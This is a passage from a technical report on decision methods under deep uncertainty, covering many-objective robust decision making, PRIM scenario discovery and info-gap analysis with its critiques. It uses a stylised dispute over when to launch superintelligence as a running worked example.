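Each of these measures reduces many futures to one number. Analysts often do the same with multiple objectives by weighting them and adding them up. A more careful approach treats the weights as uncertain. Iverson (2012), as described in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), looked for climate policies with low maximum regret across different weights on environmental and growth objectives and different assumptions about the climate. This treats a disagreement about values as another uncertainty, although the people who hold those values may be sure of them.

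Many-objective search looks for policies that no other policy dominates, without assigning weights to the objectives. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The undominated policies form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

Analysts commonly use an evolutionary algorithm to find the front. It starts with a random batch of policies, scores them on every objective and keeps those that no other policy in the batch dominates. It then alters and recombines these to make a new batch, and repeats this thousands of times. The older approach was to try one set of weights after another. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) explain in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* that this doesn't scale, because each set yields only one point on the front and three or more objectives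 require an unmanageable number of sets.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on the lake problem, a standard exercise in which a town must decide how much to pollute a nearby lake. Pollution brings economic benefits, but past an unknown threshold it causes eutrophication, in which surplus nutrients feed algae and ruin the water. Maximising a single measure of expected utility obscured the trade-off between phosphorus in the lake and the town's income, and the resulting strategy did much worse on every objective when tested under other assumptions about the lake. The many-objective search found strategies that balanced the objectives and were more robust to these changes.

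Drawing the whole front can also show that a conflict is milder than people think. Singh and colleagues cite a 2012 marine planning study by White and colleagues, which mapped the trade-offs among offshore wind farms, commercial fishing and whale watching. Planning for several objectives together prevented losses of more than $1 million, added more than $10 billion in value, and helped people avoid fights over trade-offs that turned out to be weak.

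The search can only narrow down the launch date. In the base future, any launch before 2.3 years is worse for the teacher, the official and the donor than one at 2.3 years, so the search would discard it. It would also discard any launch after 39 years for the same reason. Every date in between is on the Pareto front, because an earlier launch hurts the donor and a later one hurts the teacher. That leaves a range of almost 37 years for people to argue about.

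Singh and colleagues ask stakeholders to set their minimums only after they have seen the front. People then know what they and the others would have to give up to meet a demand, and are less likely to insist on something impossible. But a donor also knows exactly how high to set a minimum to exclude the teacher's date, so the procedure works best if people report honestly what they could accept.

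### Three worldviews beside a lake

*Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) comes closest to what AI policy would need, because it applies RDM where people disagree about what the problem is. It uses a new version of the lake model, in which an economic development would bring jobs and new residents to a town on a clean lake, but would also pollute the water and leave some current residents worse off. Nobody knows where the lake's tipping point lies, how much the development will pollute or how well the available policies work.

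The study takes three worldviews from social science's cultural theory of risk. Roughly, hierarchists trust competent authorities to keep the lake within safe limits. Egalitarians think nature is fragile and want to protect it. Individualists think the lake is resilient and care more about economic freedom. In the model, each worldview determines the assumptions about the lake, the style of regulation and the goals.

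For hierarchists and individualists, the amount of regulation in each period follows a rule that reacts to events,

regulation = *b* × (pollution − target) + *c* × warning,

where the warning signals that pollution is getting close to the threshold. The search chooses the target and the strengths *b* and *c*, along with a fourth number that sets how much job training the town offers for a given level of unemployment. Egalitarians get a fixed amount of regulation instead.

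Lempert and Turner first ran a complete RDM analysis for each worldview, with its own many-objective search and its own Pareto front. They then judged the strategies that suited one worldview by the standards of another, measuring regret as the straight-line distance from a strategy's outcome to the nearest point on the second worldview's front. They put the results in what they call a utopia–dystopia matrix, with a row for each worldview's strategy and a column for the worldview that turns out to be right. The first table of launch dates has much the same form, with a row for each person's favourite date and a column for each person's verdict.

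The matrix led them to revise the policy. They looked for a rule that egalitarians would find easier to accept, and found one that holds regulation constant until the development's pollution intensity drops below a threshold. They then searched for versions of this policy that did well in several worldviews at once. Such strategies, they say, are consistent with each worldview independently, so people could agree on one without giving up their beliefs.

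This result is encouraging, but it applies only partly to AI. The worldviews differ in their beliefs about the lake as well as in their values, and the new rule uses the difference in beliefs. Everyone can observe a fall in pollution intensity, and it gives egalitarians their own reason to worry less. Lempert justifies bundling facts and values by noting that disagreements over values often turn into disagreements over facts. That may well be true of public arguments about AI. But the teacher and the donor would disagree about the launch date even if they shared every belief about launch risk, and in the base future no observation would bring their dates together.

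### Objections and a follow-up

The lake study was a demonstration without real townspeople, and the commentaries on it in the journal *Risk Analysis* are mostly about what would happen with them. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, regards the separate analysis for each worldview as the study's main strength, because a compromise that lets people keep their values has a better chance of lasting. In the usual workshop, participants may move towards one another's values, but they typically change back when they return to their own organisations and friends.

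Linnerooth-Bayer had helped run something similar in a small Italian town at risk from landslides. Over three years, researchers condensed 43 interviews into three stories about the problem. In the first, the cause was overdevelopment of the mountain, and the remedy was trails, parks and organic gardens. In the second, the cause was heavier rain, and the remedy was concrete barriers and holding ponds. The third began with the shortage of money, so the plan would be chosen by cost-benefit analysis, which might mean moving the few most exposed households. Residents chose the story closest to their own view and rewrote it. Each group designed its preferred plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a joint package.

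This is better evidence than the lake model that people with clashing worldviews can settle on a policy, but the people in this case did it without RDM. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the matrix could have helped in the final negotiation, and asks whether such sophisticated tools might keep ordinary people from taking part.

Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, objects to starting with worldviews from a theory. Stern argues that analysts should first ask stakeholders what concerns them about the decision and then build a model that addresses those concerns, because this is more likely to produce competent and legitimate deliberation. Stern also thinks the added complexity of worldviews makes the analysis less accessible and harder to trust. The objection applies equally to the teacher, the official and the donor, who are invented and have only one concern each.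 A real heart patient might care most about who controls the technology, which a table of launch dates would not show.

*Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023) replaces the three worldviews with 49 "value personas". Each persona has four values in two opposing pairs: desire for wealth against care for nature, and desire for novelty against respect for rules. Each value can be low, medium or high, but opposites cannot both be high or both be low. This leaves seven combinations for each pair and 7 × 7 = 49 personas. A formula turns the values into model settings. A persona that cares a lot about nature and little about novelty gets fixed regulation, the opposite persona gets adaptive regulation, and the rest get a mixture.

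Personas that differed only slightly could end up with very different strategies. If real people are like this, three worldviews or three value stances are too few, and a policy that suits the extremes may not suit everyone in between. However, the authors had to invent the scores that link values to goals, and they adjusted some of them to make the results more diverse. For example, all the personas with fixed regulation did very badly economically, but the formula also gave them a lake with a very low pollution threshold, so the regulation may not be the cause.

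More worryingly, Schönwandt and colleagues did not fully reproduce the original results when they reran the original three worldviews with the original settings. The egalitarian search found a single strategy where Lempert and Turner had found a range. For hierarchists, the response to pollution outweighed the response to warnings, the reverse of the first study. Schönwandt and colleagues used different search software and did not know the original random seed. They also stopped each search after 10,000 iterations, as the original study had, although their own trials had suggested that it would take about 80,000 for every search to settle. Some strategies in the rerun are therefore probably well short of the true front, and some of the original ones could be too.

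Even for a lake with a handful of levers, which is much simpler than AI development, repeated searches did not reliably produce the same result. Schönwandt and colleagues also left the last step of the loop to later work, so nobody yet knows whether any one strategy would be robust for all 49 personas.

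## Scenario discovery and the conditions for compromise

In the slow-progress future, no launch date gives the teacher, the official and the donor each at least 80 percent of their own best result. But a single future is not enough to tell how slow progress must be to rule out this compromise, or whether the starting risk also matters. Scenario discovery is a method for answering such questions by identifying what the failures across many futures have in common.

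Planners usually write their scenarios first and then work out the consequences. Researchers at RAND reversed this order in the early 2000s (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). One reason to do so is that people with diverging interests and worldviews find it hard to write scenarios together. Scenario discovery shows them which uncertainties make a difference to the decision, without trying to bring them to a consensus (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016, *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*).

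### Peeling away the successes

The 100 futures considered here, from this reference's illustrative example, combine ten starting levels of launch risk (5 to 50 percent, in steps of 5) with ten rates of yearly decline (1 to 10 percent, in steps of 1). The background extinction rate stays at 0.1 percent. A future counts as a failure if no single delay gives all three people at least 80 percent of their own best result, and 26 of the 100 fail.

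Most analysts search for the pattern with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which works as follows:

1. Label each future a success or a failure.
2. Draw a box around all the futures.
3. For each input, try cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of its range. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box becomes too small to be useful.
5. Look back over the whole series of boxes and choose one.

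People set the labelling rule and make the final choice, and the computer does the rest. The method is called "patient" because each slice it removes is thin, typically 5 or 10 percent of the futures left in the box, so one bad cut does little harm. The full version also tries pasting slices back on at the end, though according to *REDS* (2019), many studies comparing versions of PRIM look only at the peeling.

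In the launch example, none of the ten futures with a starting risk of 5 percent is a failure, so cutting them raises the share of failures from 26 in 100 to 26 in 90. Cutting the fastest rate of safety progress would raise it by the same amount, so the software has to break the tie. If it cuts the lowest risk first, it goes on to remove every starting risk up to 30 percent, and then rates of progress of 10, 9 and 8 percent. That leaves 28 futures, 26 of them failures. Cutting the starting risk of 35 percent as well leaves 21 futures, all failures.

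Inputs that come in categories need more care. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen give an example with 110 model runs, 30 of them of interest, in which one input is a number and the other has three categories. The simple rule in step 3 throws out a whole category, along with five of the runs of interest. They get better boxes by dividing the gain by the amount of data lost,

score = (share of failures after the cut − share before) / (number of futures removed),

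which favours a thin slice of the numerical input instead.

### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts compare boxes by three measures. For the first two, there are exact definitions:

- Coverage = failures in the box / all failures
- Density = failures in the box / all futures in the box

| Box | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100 | 26 | 100% | 26% |
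| Starting risk of 35% or more | 40 | 26 | 100% | 65% |
| Starting risk of 35% or more, progress of 7% a year or less | 28 | 26 | 100% | 93% |
| Starting risk of 40% or more, progress of 7% a year or less | 21 | 21 | 81% | 100% |

Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use a box. There is no agreed measure of it, so analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs each box restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to present no more than three or four boxes, each covering two or three uncertainties.

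A larger box tends to have more coverage and less density, and extra restrictions make a box harder to explain. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, argues that no formula can make these trade-offs for every purpose, so the software should produce many boxes and let the user choose. Here the third box is the obvious choice because it contains every failure and only two successes.

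In 2010, Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. To find out when this would become unacceptably expensive, they varied nine inputs, including the supply of cheap biomass (450 to 1,000 million tons). EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the search on their data, in which 89 of the 882 simulated futures were too expensive.

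The algorithm peeled as far as it could and reached a box of 45 futures, all of them too expensive. But this box covered only 51 percent of the expensive futures and restricted six inputs. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing a larger box of 87 futures, with 75 percent coverage, 77 percent density and four restrictions. The restriction on the cost of producing biofuel was not statistically significant. Removing it raises coverage to 76 percent and lowers density to 72 percent.

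The three remaining restrictions describe a future in which cheap biomass is scarce, further supplies cost more than $150 a ton, and people barely cut back on transport when prices rise. A politician can understand this description without knowing anything about the model. However, 21 expensive futures, almost a quarter of the cases in which the policy could fail, lie outside the box. The software could not find a good enough second box for them, so they have no simple description.

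### How fast safety has to improve

In the launch example, the box means that the three people cannot reach an 80 percent compromise if a launch today would be very dangerous and safety research is slow. The next table assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and lists, for each rate of progress, the delay that gives the worst-off of the three the largest share of their own best outcome.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best compromise delay | Share of their own best that everyone gets, at least |
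|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2 years | 67% |
| 5% | 9.5 years | 74% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 84% |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 91% |

An 80 percent compromise requires launch risk to fall by about 7.5 percent a year, and a 90 percent compromise requires a fall of about 18 percent a year. When risk falls quickly, most of the danger is gone while the teacher still has a good chance of being alive. If it falls by 20 percent a year, launch risk is down to 11 percent by the compromise date, so the donor gains little by insisting on a longer wait. If it falls by only 2 percent a year, launch risk is still 42 percent at that date, and the donor would give up a lot by agreeing to launch.

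Part of the disagreement over values therefore becomes a question of fact. The teacher and the donor can ask how quickly research is reducing launch risk without settling whose lives count. If the risk is falling by 10 percent a year, there are launch dates that both could accept. If it is falling by 3 percent, there are none, and further study of the launch date will not resolve the conflict. However, nobody has a reliable way to measure the rate.

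The pattern reverses at the very bottom of the range. If launch risk fell by only 0.3 percent a year, waiting would achieve so little that an immediate launch would give even the donor 84 percent of the best possible result. All three could then agree on a launch date, but the launch would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Searching across value stances

So far each future has had one label that combined the three stances. Analysts testing a particular policy have to decide how to handle disagreement about what counts as failure. i2Insights' *Dealing with deep uncertainty* lists this among the open questions for scenario methods, since one person may want to avoid a scenario that another wants to bring about.

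An analyst could treat the value stance as one more uncertain input, so that each future appears three times, once per person. Suppose the policy is a fixed delay of 9.5 years and the acceptability bar is again 80 percent. Across 100 futures, the policy falls below the bar in 97 for the teacher, 16 for the donor and one for the official. Pooling them gives 300 cases with 114 failures. PRIM removes the official's cases first and then the donor's, leaving a box of only the teacher's cases, with a density of 97 percent and a coverage of 85 percent.

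This box is excellent by the usual measures but useless for finding a compromise, because it picks out a person instead of a condition and leaves out all 16 of the donor's failures. Pooling also reintroduces weights that no one chose. For instance, adding a second donor to the data would lower the coverage of the teacher's box from 85 to 75 percent.

Running a separate search for each stance works better. The donor's failures all lie in a box with a starting risk of at least 40 percent and progress of at most 7 percent a year, and the donor fails in 76 percent of the futures in that box. The teacher also misses the bar in all 16 futures where the donor fails. An earlier launch there would be worse for the donor and a later one worse for the teacher, so no date can satisfy both. In the other 81 futures where the teacher misses the bar, the donor still meets it, and an earlier launch might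 help. In 71 of them, all three could accept an earlier date.

The 9.5-year compromise is also fragile. As a fixed date, it passes for all three people in only three of the 100 futures, even though at least one date would pass for all three in 74.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen see a drawback in separate searches, which is that the boxes can overlap, so an analyst cannot tell which outcome to expect in the shared area. They propose a version of PRIM that handles several labels at once, such as "only the teacher fails" and "the teacher and the donor both fail". It looks for cuts that reduce the Gini impurity of the box,

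impurity = 1 − Σ *fᵢ*²,

where *fᵢ* is the share of futures with label *i*. The impurity is zero when every future in the box has the same label.

Overlap can be useful to negotiators. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, suggests searching over the policy choices instead of the uncertainties. Each stakeholder gets a box of policies that meet their goals, and any policy in the overlap is a possible compromise. If the boxes do not overlap, the stakeholders can revise their goals and search again. In the base future of the launch example, the teacher's box contains every delay up to 10.5 years and the donor's starts at 7.7 years, which leaves them a range of almost three years to bargain over. The official would accept any delay in that range.

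### How a good box can mislead

Coverage and density describe only the futures that the analyst chose to sample, which may not resemble the real world. The 26 failures in 100 do not mean that compromise has a 26 percent chance of failing, because there would have been none if the analyst had stopped at a starting risk of 30 percent. Bonham warns that official projections of climate and population lean towards moderate conditions, so analysts who rely on them test too few difficult futures. Bonham recommends spreading the futures evenly over the whole range of possibilities. A full grid like the one used here becomes impractical as inputs are added, since ten values for each of nine inputs would require a billion runs.

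The grid also pairs every starting risk with every rate of progress, though the two are probably related. If superintelligence is hard to make safe, an early launch would be very dangerous and safety research would also be slow. The futures in the failure box could then be much more likely than their share of the grid implies. But if inputs are correlated in the sampled futures, PRIM may restrict one of them when the other is the real cause.

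An input that the analyst leaves out or holds fixed can distort the results even more. In all 100 futures, the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year. If it were 1 percent, the donor would have much less reason to wait, and an 80 percent compromise would exist in every future. The conclusion that compromise depends on safety progress therefore rests on the assumption that other dangers are small. The analyst could not have found this with PRIM, which can only restrict inputs that vary.

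Boxes can also change when the data change slightly. The EMA Workbench tutorial tests this by repeating the search on ten resampled versions of Bryant and Lempert's data. The three restrictions it finally kept appeared all ten times, the one on biofuel cost appeared nine times, and two that were not in the chosen box appeared twice each. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, explain that PRIM can also miss a better box because it always takes the best next cut, and so can get stuck in a box that no single cut improves. To address this, they combine many boxes, each found in a randomly altered version of the data.

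### PRIM and its rivals

A box has straight sides parallel to the input axes, but the boundaries of real failure regions often don't fit that shape. Rotating the data before peeling can help, but each restriction then applies to a mixture of inputs, which is harder to explain. Other classifiers can follow slanted or curved boundaries directly. *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares methods by interpretability, flexibility and accuracy, and judges interpretability by how people want to use the results. Bonham's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the review, lists five uses: narrowing down a study, designing policies, comparing them, negotiating, and monitoring conditions after a decision.

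PRIM is the least flexible of the main methods in that review and among the easiest to interpret. Classification trees split the futures repeatedly, which can describe more complicated patterns but often produces many boxes. On Bryant and Lempert's data, a tree produced eight boxes, the best of which had 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density. Logistic regression estimates how likely failure is at each point, whereas PRIM treats a future just inside the edge of a box like one in the middle. Ensembles of many small models can fit almost any shape, but their results can't be stated as a simple rule.

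More flexible methods are not always more accurate. Bonham fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, an ensemble of trees, to the same simulated futures. The forest correctly classified all the futures used for training, and the regression 78 percent of them. On futures that Bonham had held back, the forest got 72 percent right and the regression 73. Bonham had deliberately chosen a simple system, so this shows only that extra flexibility can fail to improve accuracy, and that analysts should check their boxes on futures the algorithm has not seen.

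Ter Horst and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They scattered 10,000 points over a square and marked those inside a tilted rectangle as the cases of interest, with some noise around the edges. PRIM found one box with 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density. A classification tree needed three boxes to reach 70 percent coverage and 86 percent density. A newer tree method that can make slanted cuts reached 80 percent coverage and 84 percent density, but it split the rectangle into two regions with complicated boundaries. On a second, barbell-like shape, no method was best on both measures.

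They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, but their evidence is limited to two flat shapes, with settings they tuned by hand. They also judged interpretability from the number of regions and the complexity of the cuts, without asking anyone to make a decision with the results. For a negotiation between people like the teacher and the donor, it probably matters most to compare the algorithms by having people make decisions with their results.

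## Info-gap analysis and the dispute over its starting estimate

Scenario discovery needs a wide sample of futures, and its results depend on the range the analyst chooses to sample. In info-gap analysis, the analyst instead starts from one best estimate and considers larger and larger errors in it, to find how wrong it can be before a policy no longer meets the minimum acceptable standard.

Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the method for people who have an estimate but no reliable probabilities and no known worst case. Ben-Haim (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces it with a beam that carries an uncertain load. Suppose the beam is four metres long, the estimated load is 100 newtons per metre, and the beam fails if the bending moment exceeds 300 newton-metres. If the load can be wrong by up to *h* anywhere along the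 beam, the largest possible bending moment is

(100 + *h*) × 4² / 8,

which reaches 300 when *h* is 50. The beam therefore tolerates an error of 50 newtons per metre, and this is its robustness. The engineer never has to say how likely such an error is.

### The parts of the analysis

An info-gap analysis needs a model of the system, a performance requirement and a description of the uncertainty. The description is a family of sets, *U*(*h*), each containing every future that differs from the best estimate by no more than *h*. The set contains only the best estimate when *h* is zero, and expands as *h* grows. The analyst does not know the true future or how large *h* must be for the set to include it.

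The robustness of policy *j* is the largest error at which the policy still meets the requirement in every future in the set:

*ĥ*(*j*) = max { *h* : Performance(*j*, *f*) ≥ bar for every *f* in *U*(*h*) }.

In this report's launch example, the best estimate is that launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. Errors are measured as fractions of that rate, so an error of 40 percent means the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent. Launch risk still starts at 50 percent, and the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year. The donor requires a 70 percent chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. The official requires a life expectancy of 700 years for people now alive. Faster progress never hurts either of them, so the table shows how far progress can fall short of the estimate before a delay fails to meet their requirements.

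| Delay before launch | Official's life expectancy at the best estimate | Donor's survival chance at the best estimate | Shortfall the official tolerates | Shortfall the donor tolerates | Shortfall both tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 799 years | 60% | 75% | Already fails | Already fails |
| 9.5 years | 899 years | 80% | 69% | 44% | 44% |
| 14.7 years | 870 years | 87% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
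| 39 years | 548 years | 95% | Already fails | 84% | Already fails |

The 9.5-year delay meets both people's requirements as long as launch risk falls by at least 5.6 percent a year, which is 44 percent below the estimate. The 39-year delay has no robustness, because it misses the official's requirement even if the estimate is correct. A 14.7-year delay is the most robust for the two of them. It lowers the official's life expectancy by 29 years compared with the best date, but both requirements would still be met if the decline in launch risk fell much further short of the estimate.

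Ben-Haim stresses that a predicted result has zero robustness. The model predicts that the 9.5-year delay will give the official 899 years, but if the official required all 899, the slightest shortfall in progress would mean missing the requirement. The official can gain robustness only by requiring less than the model predicts.

In *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*, Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012) applied info-gap analysis to a larger model, allowing for errors in seven rates of infection and relapse. With the best estimates of these rates, the model predicted that TB cases would fall from about 4.2 percent of the initial population to 2.1 percent after ten years. A health service that promised 2.1 percent would therefore have no margin for error. In some cases, a more aggressive programme had a better predicted result but was less robust.

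### Adding the teacher

The teacher, who has 15 expected years left, might also require a life expectancy of 700 years. At the best estimate, the 9.5-year delay gives the teacher only 607, so it now has no robustness either. No other delay has any, because the teacher's requirement rules out delays of more than 5.20 years and the donor's rules out delays of less than 5.23, leaving a gap of about eleven days.

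If the teacher made a small concession and accepted 600 years, a 7.6-year delay would meet all three requirements even with a 31 percent shortfall in progress. The 9.5-year delay would also meet them, but only if the shortfall were no more than 5 percent. "No robustness" can describe a gap of eleven days or a gap of decades, so it does not show that the three people are hopelessly divided. Negotiators should therefore try several requirements before they give up on a policy.

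### Why robustness curves cross

Analysts usually plot the robustness of each policy against the requirement. Robustness falls as the requirement gets stricter, since there is less room for error, but the curves for two policies can cross. If the official requires 750 years, the 9.5-year delay tolerates a 56 percent shortfall and the 2.3-year delay only 39 percent. If the official requires 700, the 2.3-year delay is more robust, tolerating a 75 percent shortfall compared with 69 percent for the 9.5-year delay. The curves cross at about 713 years.

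They cross because the longer delay relies more on safety research, so its predicted result is better but drops faster if research goes worse than expected. An official who demands a lot has to accept that risk, while one who demands less does better with the shorter delay. In the extreme case, launching today gives the official exactly 700 years whatever the rate of progress, so no error in that rate could make it fail the 700-year requirement, though the donor would reject it.

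Ben-Haim and colleagues call such a switch a preference reversal. It matters in a negotiation because people who accept the same model and estimate can still rank two dates differently if they set different standards for an acceptable outcome.

### The chance of a windfall

An estimate can also be wrong in a favourable direction. Ben-Haim's opportuneness function measures how large an error a policy needs before an exceptionally good result becomes possible:

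*β̂*(*j*) = min { *h* : Performance(*j*, *f*) ≥ windfall for at least one *f* in *U*(*h*) }.

A smaller value is better here because it means less luck is needed. Suppose the official would regard a life expectancy of 1,000 years as a windfall. With a 9.5-year delay, safety progress would have to be 67 percent faster than estimated to reach it. The most robust delay, 14.7 years, would rule out the windfall, because so many people would die during the wait that even a perfectly safe launch would give a life expectancy of only 982 years.

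For the donor, by contrast, the longer wait improves both measures. Progress can fall further short of the estimate and still leave an acceptable outcome, and it has to be only 19 percent faster than estimated, instead of 79 percent, to give a 90 percent chance of survival. The two measures conflict for the official only because people now alive keep dying during the wait.

### A best estimate of values

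So far each stance has had its own requirement. An analyst could instead combine the three stances into one score, the weighted average of how close each person comes to their own best result, and treat the weights as uncertain. The best estimate might be one third for each weight, with errors measured as fractions of each weight and the weights always adding up to one. The requirement might be a score of at least 80 percent.

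With equal weights, the 2.3-year delay scores 84, the 9.5-year delay 89 and the 39-year delay 59. The 2.3-year delay still passes if the weights are off by up to 32 percent. An error that large raises the donor's weight from 33 to 44 percent and lowers the teacher's to 23 percent. The analysis picks the 9.5-year delay, which passes with any weights because it gives each of the three people more than 80 percent of their best.

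The difficulty is choosing the starting estimate. If the best estimate gives the donor's stance 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each, the 39-year delay scores 88 and tolerates errors of up to 63 percent, while the 2.3-year delay scores 69 and fails even with no error. This estimate reverses the verdict on both delays, and calling the weights an estimate makes choosing them look like a technical matter.

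An engineer's estimate of a load can be wrong because there is a true load, but it is not clear what would make a weight of one third on a stance wrong. The weights could be set to the share of the population that holds each stance, which a survey could measure, though this only shows how many people hold a view. The donor could reply that the people most affected cannot be surveyed because they have not been born. Info-gap analysis makes more sense for a single official who is unsure how much future people matter and wants a decision that would still be acceptable if they changed their mind.

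Measuring errors as fractions also means that anyone left out of the best estimate stays out of the analysis, because a stance with a starting weight of zero stays at zero however large the error grows. Separate requirements avoid this, although someone still has to decide who gets one.

### Sniedovich's objection to a local analysis

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher in Melbourne, has criticised info-gap analysis since 2006 and calls it "voodoo" decision-making. The main complaint in Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, is that the method is local. Its search starts at the best estimate and stops at the first failure, so a policy it finds robust near the estimate may fail nearly everywhere else. Under deep uncertainty, that estimate may be little more than a wild guess, and because the method attaches no likelihoods to futures, it gives no reason to think the truth is nearby.

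Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness reinvents the "radius of stability", a measure dating from about 1962. Engineers use it to find how large a disturbance from its normal state a system can withstand, which is reasonable when they know the normal state. Sniedovich (2012) objects to using it when uncertainty is severe and the range of possibilities is vast.

The launch example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the donor also treats the background extinction rate as uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.1 percent a year. The donor measures errors in both rates as fractions of their estimates and still requires a 70 percent chance of survival. The 39-year delay tolerates errors of up to 82 percent, while the 9.5-year delay tolerates only 43 percent, so the donor should apparently wait 39 years.

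However, even with an error of 82 percent, the extinction rate is still below 0.2 percent, so the search stopped well short of 1 percent, which is not a far-fetched rate. At 1 percent, if safety research goes as expected, the 39-year delay fails because it gives humanity a 67 percent chance, while the 9.5-year delay passes with 73 percent.

Ben-Haim and colleagues partly address this by giving each uncertain quantity its own error weight. In the TB study, they typically used half the width of its range of estimates. The donor could likewise rescale the extinction rate's error so that a 100 percent error brings the rate to 1 percent. The tolerated error then falls to 60 percent for the 39-year delay and 36 percent for the 9.5-year delay. This represents the longer wait more fairly, but the ranking is unchanged and the search still does not reach 1 percent.

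### Is a robust policy more likely to succeed?

Ben-Haim and colleagues also reply that robustness may stand in for the probability of success. If a more robust policy is more likely to meet the requirement, people can choose the policy most likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities.

In the launch example, the more robust delay is also at least as likely to succeed when only the rate of safety progress is uncertain. The 14.7-year delay satisfies the official and the donor if launch risk falls by at least 3.7 percent a year, while the 9.5-year delay requires at least 5.6 percent. Any rate that is high enough for the shorter delay is also high enough for the longer one, so the longer delay must be at least as likely to succeed. The starting estimate also makes little difference to which delay is more robust. If it were 6 percent instead of 10, the 14.7-year delay would tolerate a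 smaller shortfall but would still be the more robust of the two.

The argument fails when two rates are uncertain. Some combinations of rates favor the 39-year delay and others favor the 9.5-year delay, so which delay is more likely to succeed depends on how probable each combination is. Robustness can then be used as a proxy for probability only with a further assumption, such as that large errors are less likely than small ones.

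Some users of the method have made this assumption explicit. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29*, cites two papers co-written by Jim Hall, who had applied info-gap analysis to floods. One assumes that values become less likely further from the estimate, and the other that the true value lies in a cluster around it. Sniedovich regards this as an admission that the original theory cannot justify its focus on the estimate.

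The assumption is reasonable for a river with a long flow record. It is much harder to defend for the rate at which research will make superintelligence safer, because nobody has measured that rate and the people who estimate it may all make the same mistakes. For AI, the minimum rate of progress required for a launch date, such as 3.7 percent a year, therefore seems more useful to report than the tolerated error of 63 percent. People who reject the 10 percent estimate can still judge whether 3.7 percent is plausible.

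The dispute also concerns how to describe the method. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend the option that gives a good enough outcome "under the widest set of circumstances". Sniedovich answers in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 21* (2010) that a local measure cannot find the widest range of satisfactory outcomes. The donor's case shows that Sniedovich is right on this point, because the method finds only the widest range centred on the estimate that contains no failures.

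### Info-gap analysis as worst-case reasoning

Ben-Haim and colleagues say that info-gap analysis differs in practice from a worst-case strategy because nobody has to know the worst case. Sniedovich replies that info-gap analysis is a simple instance of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Under that rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

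Sniedovich's claim is easier to see if we imagine a game. A player chooses a policy *j* and an error *h*. An opponent then picks the worst future in *U*(*h*). The player wins *h* points if the policy still meets the requirement, and nothing otherwise. The player's best guaranteed score is

max over *j* and *h* of [ min over *f* in *U*(*h*) of score(*j*, *h*, *f*) ],

which is the robustness of the most robust policy. The opponent never gets to choose from all possible futures, only from those within the error that the player selected. This is why both sides have a point. The calculation does contain a worst case, but nobody has to identify one for the whole range of possibilities.

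Troffaes and Gosling (2011) examined the connection in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, which drew on discussions with both Ben-Haim and Sniedovich. In their example, customs officials decide how many of 250 imported animals to test for a dangerous disease. Missing an infection costs 10 million units, and slaughtering the herd costs 100,000. Nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected, so each info-gap set contains the probabilities from zero up to *h*.

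If the officials will accept an expected cost of at most 3 million, the most robust choice is to test ten animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.15 percent. If they instead start with 0.15 percent as the highest plausible probability and minimise the worst expected cost, they also test ten animals. Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the two approaches give the same choice when the cost limit and the error range correspond in this way.

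Troffaes and Gosling also give examples where the approaches differ. In the first, the costs of two policies jump past the limit at the same error, so info-gap analysis ranks them equally, even if one is always cheaper. The worst-case rule picks the cheaper one. In the second, both policies cost nothing within the range of errors that the worst-case analyst considers, but one still costs nothing when the error is twice as large. The worst-case rule treats them as equal, while info-gap analysis picks the safer one. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would side with the worst-case rule in the first example and with info-gap analysis in the second.

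For most decisions, then, the practical difference is that a worst-case analysis requires people to agree beforehand on how large an error to guard against, while an info-gap analysis requires them to agree on what result would be good enough. The second question seems better to put to the teacher, the official and the donor, because each can answer it for themselves without knowing anything about AI safety research.

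### A comparison with RDM

Info-gap analysis is still used despite the objections. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to help set up planning problems, list it with RDM among the common methods for deep uncertainty. A 2012 comparison shows how much the choice between these two methods can affect the advice.

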